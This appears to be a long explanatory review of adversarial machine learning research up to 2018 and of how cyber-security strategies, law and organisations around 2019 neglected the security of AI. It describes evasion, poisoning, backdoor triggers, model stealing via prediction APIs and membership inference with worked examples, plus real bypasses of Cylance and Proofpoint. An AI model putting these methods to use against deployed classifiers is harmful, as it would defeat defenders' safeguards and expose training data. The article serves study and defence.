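# Why cyber-security planning neglected the security of AI systems, and what changed after 2019

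## How an AI system can be attacked, and what researchers knew by 2018

Attackers can target an artificial intelligence (AI) system as they would any other software, by stealing passwords or exploiting bugs in the server it runs on. Most modern AI systems also learn their behaviour from data, which gives attackers more options. They can craft an input that the system misjudges, tamper with the data it learns from, or query it until they can copy it or tell whose records it was trained on. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks on learning systems and of defences against them. The field predates the current AI boom, with early papers on spam filters going back to at least 2004.

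Around 2019, governments and companies were including AI in their plans against cybercrime, mostly as a tool for defenders, but few planned for attacks on the AI itself. One possible explanation is that nobody yet knew enough about such attacks. This can be checked against the research published up to 2018.

### Three subjects under one name

"AI and cyber-security" can mean three things. AI for security means using AI to detect, prevent or respond to cyber attacks, as spam filters do, or programs that flag unusual traffic on a company network. Criminals' use of AI includes cloning a voice for a fraudulent phone call or generating a thousand phishing emails, and in these cases the AI works as its makers intended. Security of AI means protecting AI systems, their data and their models from deliberate attacks.

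The same product can raise more than one of these issues. An AI malware detector is AI for security, but a malware author who works out how to evade it has created a problem in the security of AI. In their 2019 article *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi describe a related case. If an organisation installs an AI system to detect intrusions, and an attacker has already planted hidden behaviour in it, the attacker can make sure that a particular intrusion goes unnoticed. A plan that only adds more AI for defence therefore increases the number of systems that need defending.

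Cyber-security planning consists of national strategies, standards and law, as well as organisations' own security budgets, rules and procedures. Much of the routine work assumes that a flaw is a mistake in a program. Someone finds the mistake, it gets a number in CVE (the public numbering system for known software vulnerabilities), the maker releases a fix, and customers install it. Companies that follow a secure development lifecycle, a procedure that builds security checks into each stage of making software, try to catch mistakes before release. Attacks on learned behaviour, such as evasion, fit this routine badly.

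### Evasion

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Spammers were doing this before researchers had a theory of it, by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a formal game in which the spammer is penalised for each change and rewarded for each message that gets through. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which scores a message by adding up how much more typical each word is of spam than of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer could add at most 20 words to each message and chose those most typical of legitimate mail. In a test on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam, the filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms,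 which mostly preserves the sales pitch, the filter missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated this spammer, and it missed only 93. But it had to know the spammer's costs and assume that the spammer played optimally. When the researchers let the two sides keep taking turns at adding words, the filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled.

Their spammer also knew every weight in the filter, which real spammers rarely do. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Their attacker has only a test account behind the filter and can see which messages arrive. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that gets through and a spam message that does not, then changes the legitimate message to match the spam one difference at a time, keeping each change only if the message still gets through. The attacker also looks for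 single changes to the original spam that can replace two of the remaining differences, so that the final message gets past the filter while staying close to the original spam.

Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. When the attack used a list of 1,000 common English words, the median disguise took 34 word changes against a naive Bayes filter and 12 against a maximum entropy filter, another common type. Finding the disguise took about 25,000 test messages against the first filter and 10,000 against the second, which is probably manageable for a professional spammer. The attack failed at the first step in 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second, because swapping words between the two starting messages never exposed a word that mattered.

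In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, carried the idea over to malware in PDF files, with a recipe that works on many kinds of model. Say the model computes a suspicion score $g(x)$ for a file $x$. Starting from a malicious file $x_0$, the attacker looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max},$$

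that is, the least suspicious file within a fixed number of changes. The method is gradient descent: work out which small change lowers the score fastest, make it, repeat. PDF files restrict the attacker, since removing an object tends to corrupt the file, so the attack could only add keywords. Against a linear classifier, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough. An attacker who had never seen the classifier, and had trained a stand-in on just 100 files labelled by it, did only slightly worse.

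Neural networks appeared much harder to attack in the same experiment because a network's score is nearly flat far from the boundary between clean and malicious files, which left gradient descent with almost no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that made the file look more like ordinary PDFs, the search could lower the score again.

Up to this point the work concerned security software, which is expected to face attackers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a similar weakness in image recognition. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and for every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled quite different things "ostrich". They called such inputs "adversarial examples",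 a term that is still used.

These examples affect a network very differently from random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half of them correctly. Changes about a sixteenth of that size, chosen by the attacker, reduced accuracy to zero. An attacker can also prepare the examples on one network and use them on another, though the success rate varies widely. Across pairs of digit classifiers, the error rate on examples made for a different classifier ranged from 2% to 87%. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single faint pattern can make a network misread most natural pictures it is added to, and that the same pattern works on other networks too.

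### A worked example, and why there is no line to fix

At first researchers suspected that neural networks were too complicated, too wildly curved, to behave well between their training examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation that applies even to the plainest model there is. A linear filter multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score $w \cdot x$. If an attacker adds a small change $\eta$ to the input, the score becomes

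$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta.$$

If an attacker can change each feature by at most $\epsilon$, the most damaging attack changes every feature by the full $\epsilon$, in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. With $n$ features and weights of average size $m$, this shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The total shift therefore grows with the number of features, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

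Now put numbers in. A spam filter has 1,000 features with weights of average size 0.1, and a message scores 0.8 above the threshold, so the filter blocks it. The spammer moves each feature by 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. The score falls by

$$0.01 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 1.0,$$

which leaves the message 0.2 below the threshold, and it goes through. No single feature has moved enough for anyone to notice. With 100 features instead of 1,000, the same trick would shift the score by 0.1 and the verdict would stand. Random nudges of 0.01 would mostly cancel out; if the weights are all about the same size, the typical shift is around 0.03. A tester who throws random variations at this filter will therefore find it very stable.

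The weakness in the filter above differs from a coding error. When a programmer forgets to check the length of an input and an attacker exploits that, the program does something the programmer never intended, and the programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. The filter has no faulty line, because its code multiplies and adds correctly. Each weight it learned from the training data may be a sensible summary of how often a word appears in spam. The weakness lies in all thousand weights together. A stricter threshold makes the attacker work slightly harder but also blocks more legitimate mail.

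Retraining produces new weights, which have their own worst direction. It can still help. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on attacked images of digits and cut its error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4%, so a confidence score gave little warning of a mistake. Because adversarial examples carry over between models, replacing one vendor's product with another's may not remove the problem either.

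By 2018 researchers had largely answered the objection that an attacker in the street cannot edit individual pixels, by showing that physical objects can also fool AI systems. Taddeo and colleagues cite a 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle, and specially made eyeglasses that led a recognition system to misidentify their wearers. They point out that a similar trick might open a door controlled by a camera.

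### Poisoning and backdoors

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input and leaves the model unchanged. An attacker can also interfere earlier, while the model is still learning. Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley made this distinction in their 2006 paper "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" They called attacks that exploit a finished model "exploratory" and attacks that manipulate its training "causative", and later researchers adopted these terms.

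Poisoning, the main causative attack, means tampering with training data so that the model learns something wrong. It can be easier than it sounds, because many systems collect their training data from the outside world. An attacker who cannot break into a company's database may still be able to email the company. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, including several of the same Berkeley researchers, showed that control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes, a working spam filter, useless. The researchers also aimed the attack at single messages, to stop a victim from receiving a particular email.

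In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) tested how much one bad training example could harm a standard type of classifier that had to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 from 1. They added one wrongly labelled image to the training data, retrained the classifier, calculated which change to the image would raise the error most, made that change and repeated the process. In the runs they display, this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training set had only 100 images and the attacker knew all of them, so the figures are close to a worst case. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov acknowledged this and noted that a real attacker could use similar data collected elsewhere.

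The example best known outside the field comes from medicine. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) studied models that predict a number, whereas earlier work had mostly studied models that pick a category. One of their data sets came from about 5,700 patients on Warfarin, a blood thinner that doctors must dose within narrow limits. The model predicts each patient's weekly dose from demographic details, other medicines and two genes. The attacker adds invented patients to the training data, each with values inside the normal range. To choose them, the attacker solves one optimisation problem inside another, looking for the false records that do the most damage after the model has been fitted to the real and false records together.

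When false records made up 20% of the training data, the dose predicted by one common type of linear model changed by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. With 8% false records, it still changed by at least 75% for half the patients. The experiment used research records and no patient took a wrong dose, although Taddeo and colleagues, who repeat the 8% figure in their article, describe the patients as "relying on the system for their treatment". An attacker would also need considerable access to supply one record in twelve. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested a cruder attack on the same task and found that even 2% false records reduced the number of patients for whom the model predicted an acceptable dose.

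Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence, TRIM, which fits the model, keeps the records closest to its predictions, refits on those alone and repeats until the result settles. In most of their experiments, this kept the error within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. Older statistical methods for handling outliers did far worse, and sometimes worse than no defence at all, because they were designed for random errors rather than errors an attacker had disguised as normal data. Security teams face this danger themselves. Jagielski and colleagues note that threat-detection models learn from reports on shared platforms such as VirusTotal, where attackers can file reports too.

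A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The best-known early demonstration is a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University. In what appears to be a summary of this study, Taddeo and colleagues write that the researchers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a network's training set and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network read ordinary stop signs correctly but took any stop sign with the sticker for a speed-limit sign. An accuracy test on normal pictures will not reveal the backdoor, because the network classifies those pictures correctly. The buyer of a ready-made model can test it, but is poorly placed to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

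### Stealing a model and exposing its data

By the mid-2010s Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller firms such as BigML were renting out machine learning over the internet. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model, and anyone with access could send it queries. Model stealing means copying a model, either by taking its files, as in ordinary theft, or by querying it repeatedly. The second method turned out to need surprisingly few queries.

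Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, exploited the fact that these services returned a precise confidence value with each answer. In a logistic regression, a very common model, the confidence for an input $x$ with $d$ features is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}, \quad \text{so} \quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta.$$

Each query thus gives the attacker one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown numbers that define the model, so $d+1$ queries are normally enough to solve for all of them with school algebra. An attack on Amazon's service perfectly copied a model that read digits, using 650 queries in 70 seconds. Copying decision trees on BigML required a cleverer search and up to 4,013 queries, or about 35 minutes.

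Hiding the confidence values and returning only the verdict does not reliably prevent an attacker from copying a model. Lowd and Meek's spammer also saw only the verdict, and Tramèr and colleagues extended their 2005 algorithm to copy models under this restriction. The attack needed up to 100 times as many queries, but for several types of model the copy still matched the target on more than 99% of possible inputs. The researchers ran these tests on models they had trained in their own accounts, and they had told the affected services in February 2016. Theft harms the model's owner, and a thief who copies a fraud detector can also practise evading it in private for as long as it takes.

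Membership inference threatens the privacy of people whose records were used to train a model. The attacker works out from the model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals that they have the disease. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, based their attack on the observation that models often respond differently, for instance more confidently, to records they were trained on. To learn what the difference looks like, the attacker trains "shadow models" on the same service as the target, using data the attacker has chosen and therefore knows. The attacker then labels the shadow models' answers by whether each record was in the training data, and uses them to train another model that classifies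 the target's answers.

For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, where random guessing would give 50%. On Texas hospital discharge records, it was above 70%. Shokri and colleagues attributed much of the leak to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely, and noted that the services did not warn customers about this. The survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) credits them with the first attack of this kind on machine learning.

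### Tay, the case the public knew

Very little of this reached the newspapers, but the case of Tay did. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was designed to talk like an American teenager, and Microsoft promised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Groups of users fed it racist and abusive material. Within hours Tay was praising Hitler and insulting women and minorities, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised two days after the launch. He wrote that some users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, and that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

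Tay is usually listed as a poisoning attack, but the label fits only loosely. Tay produced some of its worst posts because users told it to repeat what they said, which involves no learning, and Microsoft never published a technical account that would separate those posts from the rest. Lee still described the episode in security terms, using the words "attack", "vulnerability" and "oversight". But it was easy to remember as an embarrassing story about online behavior, and a company without a chatbot could feel it had nothing to learn from the episode.

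### What was in print

In December 2017 Biggio and Roli published *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field subtitled "Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning". The work had also reached computer-security researchers. Tramèr and colleagues presented theirs at USENIX Security and Jagielski and colleagues at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, two of the main academic conferences on computer security. Politicians had heard about it as well. Jagielski and colleagues mention a US Senate subcommittee hearing, "The Dawn of AI", at which experts from universities and industry stressed that designers of machine-learning systems should take these weaknesses into account.

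Before 2019 began, researchers had published attacks using evasion, poisoning, backdoors, model stealing and membership inference. Of the main attacks, only prompt injection, in which a piece of text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, came later, with the systems it targets. The danger was therefore known by 2018, though a sceptic could reasonably have questioned its urgency, because nearly all the models attacked were in laboratories and there were few confirmed attacks by real criminals outside spam.

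## AI enters cyber-security plans as a defence (up to 2019)

While researchers were publishing these attacks, most cyber-security planners were interested in AI because they had too few skilled analysts for the number of attacks they faced, and they hoped machines could take over part of the work. The best-known demonstration was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held in Las Vegas in August 2016.

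Seven teams had each built a machine to compete in DARPA's contest without human help. Every machine received programs it had not seen before, searched them for flaws, repaired its own copies and tried to exploit the same flaws in its rivals' copies. The winning machine, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. A software vendor can take weeks or months to repair a flaw, so machines that could do it within minutes looked like a way for defenders to catch up. The contest was easier than real life because the programs ran on a small operating system that DARPA had made for it. Mayhem later played against human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference and came last.

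Mayhem and its rivals relied mainly on program analysis. They fed programs large numbers of altered inputs to make them crash, or worked out mathematically which inputs would reach a given piece of code. Because so little of their behaviour was learned from data, attackers had few ways to poison or evade them. Many of the AI security products that companies were buying by 2019 were more exposed, because they had learned from data what an attack looks like. Plans of the time tended to call both kinds of system "AI".

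### Robustness, response and resilience

Taddeo and colleagues group the hoped-for benefits of AI into robustness, response and resilience. Robustness is a system's capacity to keep behaving as expected when it receives faulty inputs, and AI can improve it through software that tests and repairs itself. Response is the capacity to defeat an attack without waiting for a person. Products that generated decoys for attackers were already on sale, and later systems might refine their strategy after each success and launch counter-attacks. Resilience is the capacity to withstand attacks, which AI supports by flagging unusual activity and finding information about threats for human analysts.

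They also expected that if software could find and repair "zero-days" by itself, these flaws would lose much of their value on the black market. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and attackers pay well for one because no patch exists.

Taddeo and colleagues cite an estimate that the market for AI in cyber-security would grow from $1 billion in 2016 to $34.8 billion by 2025, or about 48% a year. They also cite a forecast that AI would handle half of all threat and anomaly detection by 2022. These forecasts show what buyers and investors expected, but they are little evidence of how well the products worked.

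Governments were also buying AI for cyber defence. Defence Digital's *Machine learning for cyber defence* (2020) describes a British military project that had already changed the live system analysts used to defend the Ministry of Defence's networks. According to Taddeo and colleagues, AI was also helping to protect transport, hospitals, energy and water supply.

### The argument against trusting it

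Taddeo and colleagues accepted most of these benefits but concluded that trust in such systems was unwarranted. They used "trust" in a narrow philosophical sense, to mean handing over a task with little or no control over how the other party does it. "Reliance" means handing over the task while keeping some control, including the power to stop it.

Taddeo and colleagues argue that trust is reasonable when one can predict from someone's record how they are likely to behave, and can accept the harm if the prediction is wrong. The record of an AI system that may be under attack does not support such a prediction, since a backdoor would leave no sign in it. Testing does not solve this problem, because there are far too many ways to alter an input to try them all. Even after an attack has begun, the system's behaviour may change so little that nobody notices. Since organisations therefore cannot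 assess how likely such systems are to behave well, Taddeo and colleagues conclude that they may still use them but must keep monitoring them.

Taddeo and colleagues were criticising the language of "trustworthy AI", which was spreading through standards and official guidelines in 2019. The dispute is partly about words, because the European Commission's ethics guidelines of April 2019 use "trustworthy" throughout but also call for human oversight and resilience to attack. A company that followed them would be doing much of what Taddeo and colleagues call reliance. The more practical disagreement is about when to check a product. A certificate records how the product performed on the day of the test, while their argument implies that the important checks come after it goes into use.

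They made three recommendations, meant above all for AI that protects critical national infrastructure:

- *In-house development.* Suppliers should build their own models, and should collect, check and store the training data themselves. A break-in at a cloud provider could otherwise expose both the model and its data.
- *Adversarial training.* Developers should train the system against simulated attacks. Standards should require this and also set how sophisticated the simulated attacks must be, since weak ones give weak protection.
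- *Parallel monitoring.* The supplier should keep a clone of the system in controlled conditions, attack it regularly to learn how it behaves, and compare the deployed system with it around the clock. Any divergence above a set threshold raises an alert.

None of these measures is enough on its own. In-house development does not stop an attacker from sending the finished system misleading inputs. Adversarial training makes attacks succeed less often but does not prevent them all. A clone is good for detecting whether someone has tampered with the deployed system or whether that system has since learned from bad data. But the clone would make the same mistake on the same misleading input, and would contain any backdoor planted before the copying. Taddeo and colleagues also conceded that the full set of measures might cost too much for ordinary commercial products, and expected smaller firms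 to adopt only some of them.

### What the strategies and the law contained

According to Taddeo and colleagues, the latest cyber-security or defence strategies of Australia, China, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US explicitly mentioned AI capabilities. A mention alone does not show whether a government saw AI as a tool, a threat or something to protect.

The White House's *National Cyber Strategy of the United States of America* (2018) was the country's first fully worked-out cyber strategy in 15 years. In the chapter on prosperity, the government promised to examine the use of emerging technologies such as AI and quantum computing "while addressing risks inherent in their use and application", but it did not name the risks. A page later, the strategy lists AI among the technologies in which the United States should lead. The government also promised to protect cutting-edge technologies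 from theft by adversaries.

This strategy thus treats AI mainly as a tool, and also as an asset to protect. Protecting that asset overlaps with the security of AI, since spies can steal models. But the proposed measures come from economic policy, such as reviewing foreign investment and protecting patents and trade secrets. They would not help an organisation whose model someone had poisoned or fooled. Under cyber-security, the strategy has separate headings for maritime transport and space systems but not for AI.

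The same strategy shows that the White House could plan for a technical danger well in advance. In 2018 no quantum computer could break the encryption that protects internet traffic. The strategy nevertheless told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to collect, evaluate and standardise new encryption methods that could resist quantum computers, and it called for government systems to adopt them quickly. Attacks on machine learning had already worked against real filters and commercial services, but the strategy covered them only in half a sentence about "risks". One difference is that NIST had candidate encryption methods to compare, whereas defences for AI were in a much worse state.

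Britain's older plan, HM Government's *National Cyber Security Strategy 2016-2021* (2016), committed £1.9 billion over five years and mentions neither AI nor machine learning. Its definition of cyber-security covers hardware, software, data and services, so it includes AI systems as it would any other program. The research priorities include "autonomous systems", but it is unclear whether this means robots or, as in the glossary, groups of internet networks under one organisation's routing control. The strategy also lists developments to watch for future threats, including digital currencies, the criminal marketplace and internet-connected industrial controls. The list omits AI, although Microsoft's chatbot Tay had been in the news that year.

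This seems to contradict the claim by Taddeo and colleagues that the British strategy mentions AI. They may have been thinking of a companion document, the interim cyber-security science and technology strategy that the UK Government published in 2017, which has a heading for automation, machine learning and AI. A summary on Wired-Gov, a government announcements website, describes AI as "a key tool in identifying and responding to cyber security threat". British plans therefore went from not mentioning AI to presenting it as a security tool within about a year.

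The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act*, a 2019 law, gave the EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, a stronger role and set up a system for certifying the security of digital products and services. Article 51 sets the goals that every certification scheme must pursue, such as finding and disclosing vulnerabilities and controlling access to data. Taddeo and colleagues pointed out that none of these goals mentions AI. They warned that certification would only partly improve the security of digital products unless ENISA also addressed AI.

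The Act's silence on AI means less than it would in a strategy, because its goals cover digital products in general and an AI product can be certified like any other. But the goals do not suit the kind of flaw that AI systems have. One goal is that products should ship without publicly known vulnerabilities. In 2019, whether neural networks met this goal depended on how strictly it was read, since every network arguably had such a vulnerability but no database listed it. The Act remained the basis of EU certification until the end of the period and beyond, and the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) is a proposal to replace it.

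In all three places, planners gave criminals' use of AI hardly more attention than they gave attacks on AI. The threats they planned for were hostile states, organised criminals, ransomware and unpatched software.

### Two AI security products that researchers fooled

In 2019, researchers got past two commercial products that used machine learning to keep attackers out. Both attacks followed patterns already described in the academic literature.

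Cylance, which BlackBerry bought in February 2019, sold antivirus software that used a model to judge from a file's features whether it was malicious. That July, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, reported that the product strongly favoured files resembling a particular video game. When they attached harmless text from the game to malicious files, the product accepted most of them. The malware still worked because the computer never ran the added text. Spammers had long used the same trick to get past filters. BlackBerry disputed that the technique was a "universal bypass", saying it affected one component under certain circumstances, and released a fix.

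The second product was Proofpoint's Email Protection, which scored incoming messages and wrote the scores into each email's technical headers. Two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, collected enough of these scores to train a copy of the model. They could then study the copy in private, learn what raised or lowered a score, and write messages that the real product would rate as safer. The attack combined model stealing with evasion. Tramèr and colleagues had shown three years earlier how much a model's confidence values can reveal about it, and Proofpoint's headers exposed similar information.

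The flaw was listed in the public catalogue as CVE-2019-20634, which was very unusual for a weakness in learned behaviour. Customers could use the number to look up the product and ask what the vendor had done. The entry covers only that product, but any other filter that reveals detailed scores may have the same problem. Both demonstrations came from researchers rather than criminals, so they show that the products could be attacked, but not how often they were.

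### Inside 28 organisations

The best evidence of what ordinary organisations were doing comes from a Microsoft paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and the other ten were small or medium-sized. At each one, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building machine-learning models and the person responsible for security, though sometimes one person did both jobs. Ten organisations worked in cyber-security, five worked in healthcare and four were government bodies. The rest ranged from banks and consultancies to a publisher and a food processor.

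Siva Kumar and colleagues chose organisations with fairly mature machine learning, most of them in lines of work where security matters a great deal. All of them knew the secure development lifecycle for ordinary software, so the sample probably made the field look better prepared than it was. However, the sample was small and left out start-ups, and most of the organisations had their headquarters in the United States or Europe.

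All 28 organisations said the security of AI mattered to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that the main worries were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

The paper gives two different counts of organisations without the right tools. The introduction says "25 out of the 28", while the findings say 22 out of 25, because three government organisations did not answer satisfactorily. The second count is probably right, since it matches a table with 22 answers of "no" and three of "yes". However, that table shows whether organisations secure their machine-learning systems today, not whether they have the right tools. By either count, close to nine in ten of those who answered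 were unprepared.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Poisoning came top with 10 votes, followed by model stealing with 6. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, and backdoors got 4 each. Membership inference got 3 and adversarial examples 2. These votes add up to 29, although only 28 organisations took part and each had one vote. The table of organisation types also adds up to 29, so one organisation may have been counted twice, but an error of one vote would not reverse the ranking.

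Adversarial examples came near the bottom of the ranking, although they had dominated academic research since 2013. No one chose attacks through physical objects, perhaps because none of these organisations made cars or drones. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came top because of Tay, and a financial technology company told them it feared a similar attack on the system that recommended products to its customers. Banks and retailers had the familiar worries of losing client data or having a proprietary algorithm copied, but now through attacks on their AI systems.

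Many security analysts expected popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to resist attack already, because large companies had released them. Sixteen organisations built their models with such toolkits. Ten rented machine learning as a service, and one interviewee said they expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Only two organisations built their systems from scratch, so the in-house development that Taddeo and colleagues recommended was far from normal practice.

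Microsoft had created its own secure development lifecycle after an earlier shock. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through its web-server software by exploiting an error in a single line of code. The following January the company stopped writing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and the habits formed in those months became a standard procedure. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista. By 2020, 122 organisations used some form of the lifecycle. Siva Kumar and colleagues went through it stage by stage and found that almost every step lacked a counterpart for machine learning:

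| Stage | What existed for ordinary software | What was missing for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Development | ATT&CK, a searchable catalogue of attackers' techniques from the non-profit MITRE | A shared catalogue of attacks on models |
| Development | Secure coding rules for the main programming languages | Consolidated guidance, apart from some for TensorFlow |
| Development | Tools that check code before and while it runs | Checks on a model without running it; tests for theft and privacy attacks |
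| Development | Standard logs of security events | An agreed list of events worth recording |
| Development | Sigma, a common format for sharing detection rules | Rules that analysts could share, and any clear view of how models were running |
| Deployment | Automatic security tests each time developers change the code | Attack tests built into the same process |
| Deployment | Red teams | AI red teams, apart from a first one at Facebook |
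| Deployment | Centres where customers can inspect source code | A way to inspect models and the services that run them |
| Under attack | CVE numbers and severity scores | An accepted way to score flaws, and scanners to find them |
| Under attack | Isolation of an infected machine | A way to isolate a model on which other systems depend |
| Under attack | Procedures for examining a compromised machine | Agreement on what to examine: the model, its data or the queries |
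| Under attack | Regular patches | Guidance on repairing a model and proving that the repair worked |

The last row shows how the gaps build on one another. Microsoft could respond to the attack on Tay by switching Tay off, but a company cannot so easily switch off models running inside thousands of customers' devices. If the company retrains the model instead, it needs to show that the new version performs as well as the old one and resists the same attack. Retraining alone does not guarantee this. Without logs, investigators may not know which attack the retrained model needs to resist.

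The interviewees were speaking to a company that sells machine learning as a service, and nobody checked their answers against their organisations' systems. The organisations were probably less prepared than the interviewees reported, since they had little reason to exaggerate their lack of preparation to a supplier.

### Who was already working on the problem

Even so, there was a fair amount of work on the security of AI, much of it in 2019. Three years after its contest in Las Vegas, DARPA launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop AI that is harder to fool. In February 2019 the US president issued an executive order on AI that called for national standards for reliable, robust and trustworthy systems. One of its stated objectives was that technical standards should minimise vulnerability to attack by malicious actors. In May NIST asked the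 public for comments. Taddeo and colleagues expected it to define the standards by the end of the year, but in August it instead published a plan for taking part in standards work.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had set up a committee on AI. One of its projects, still at the proposal stage, was a technical report on how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Technical reports inform readers but don't set requirements. Robustness in such documents also covers unintended problems, such as poor light for a camera, so a system can be rated as robust and still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. China's electronics standards institute had formed three working groups on AI. Taddeo and colleagues called these efforts "still embryonic".

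By the summer, policymakers could read a fuller account in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center that explained evasion and poisoning to readers without technical training. Comiter compared evasion to the inflatable tanks that the Allies used to mislead German air reconnaissance before D-Day. The observers were looking for certain patterns, and anyone who knew those patterns could reproduce them. He argued that existing security policy could not cope with attacks that need neither a coding mistake nor a break-in.

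He proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the rules that companies must follow to handle card payments. An organisation would consider the risk of attack before deciding to use AI for a task, make attacks harder, and plan for when one succeeded. Regulators would make this compulsory for government use, for anyone selling AI to the government, and for private uses where an attack could do severe harm. Lower-risk uses would be exempt so that the rules did not hold back innovation.

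Comiter sometimes claimed more than the evidence supported. He opens with a terrorist putting tape on stop signs so that self-driving cars detect a green light. Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who worked on the experiments behind such stories, described a more modest result at a workshop that year. Black and white stickers made a detection system identify a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. The system identified it correctly once the car was very close, though that might be too late to brake. The experiment tested a research system rather than a complete car with maps and other safeguards.

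Li spoke at a National Academies meeting recorded in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, devoted a panel to attacks on AI systems. Officials could not simply have ordered everyone to install a defence, because the available defences were unreliable. Li estimated that perhaps 90% of the known methods for detecting or resisting attacks would fail once an attacker adapted to them. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University said that researchers had presented many new defences at one major conference in 2018 and that others had broken them by the next one.

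Kolter's own work sought defences that could be proven to hold. The researcher sets a limit on how much an attacker may change an input, calculates the worst result any such change could have, and trains the network to classify the input correctly even then. On handwritten digits, this gave proven protection with no loss of accuracy. On a standard set of small colour photographs, the network was provably right only about 46% of the time, and training took about 50 times as much computation as usual. The proof also covers only the kind of change the researcher specified.

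Researchers had made more progress on privacy. Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain described a method called PATE, which splits sensitive records into separate groups, trains one model on each group and lets the models vote. Each person's record can influence only one vote, and a little random noise added to the count hides that influence. Papernot thought that machine learning might eventually become easier to secure than ordinary software, because so much of it can be written as mathematics. He pointed to cryptography, which made progress once researchers had defined precisely what attackers could do. But he said that no current model was fit for uses where security or safety was at stake.

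In a question from the floor about AI for security, Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa suggested that attackers could stage large numbers of fake attacks instead of hiding, and so flood defenders with false alarms. Analysts would then have to check the alarms by hand, which would use up the time the AI system was bought to save.

Industry was also beginning to pay attention. In February 2019 the research firm Gartner published its first report on adversarial machine learning, which advised companies to prepare for corrupted data, stolen models and adversarial inputs. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention initiatives at Google, Microsoft and IBM. Gary McGraw, a software security veteran, warned in 2019 that securing machine learning would be among "the defining cybersecurity struggles of the next decade" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

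### How little attention was it?

The one figure in circulation for the size of the whole effort was Jason Matheny's estimate that only around 1% of AI research spending went to security. Ben Buchanan, his colleague at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported it in an article for CSET. Matheny was well placed to judge because he was CSET's founding director, had led IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

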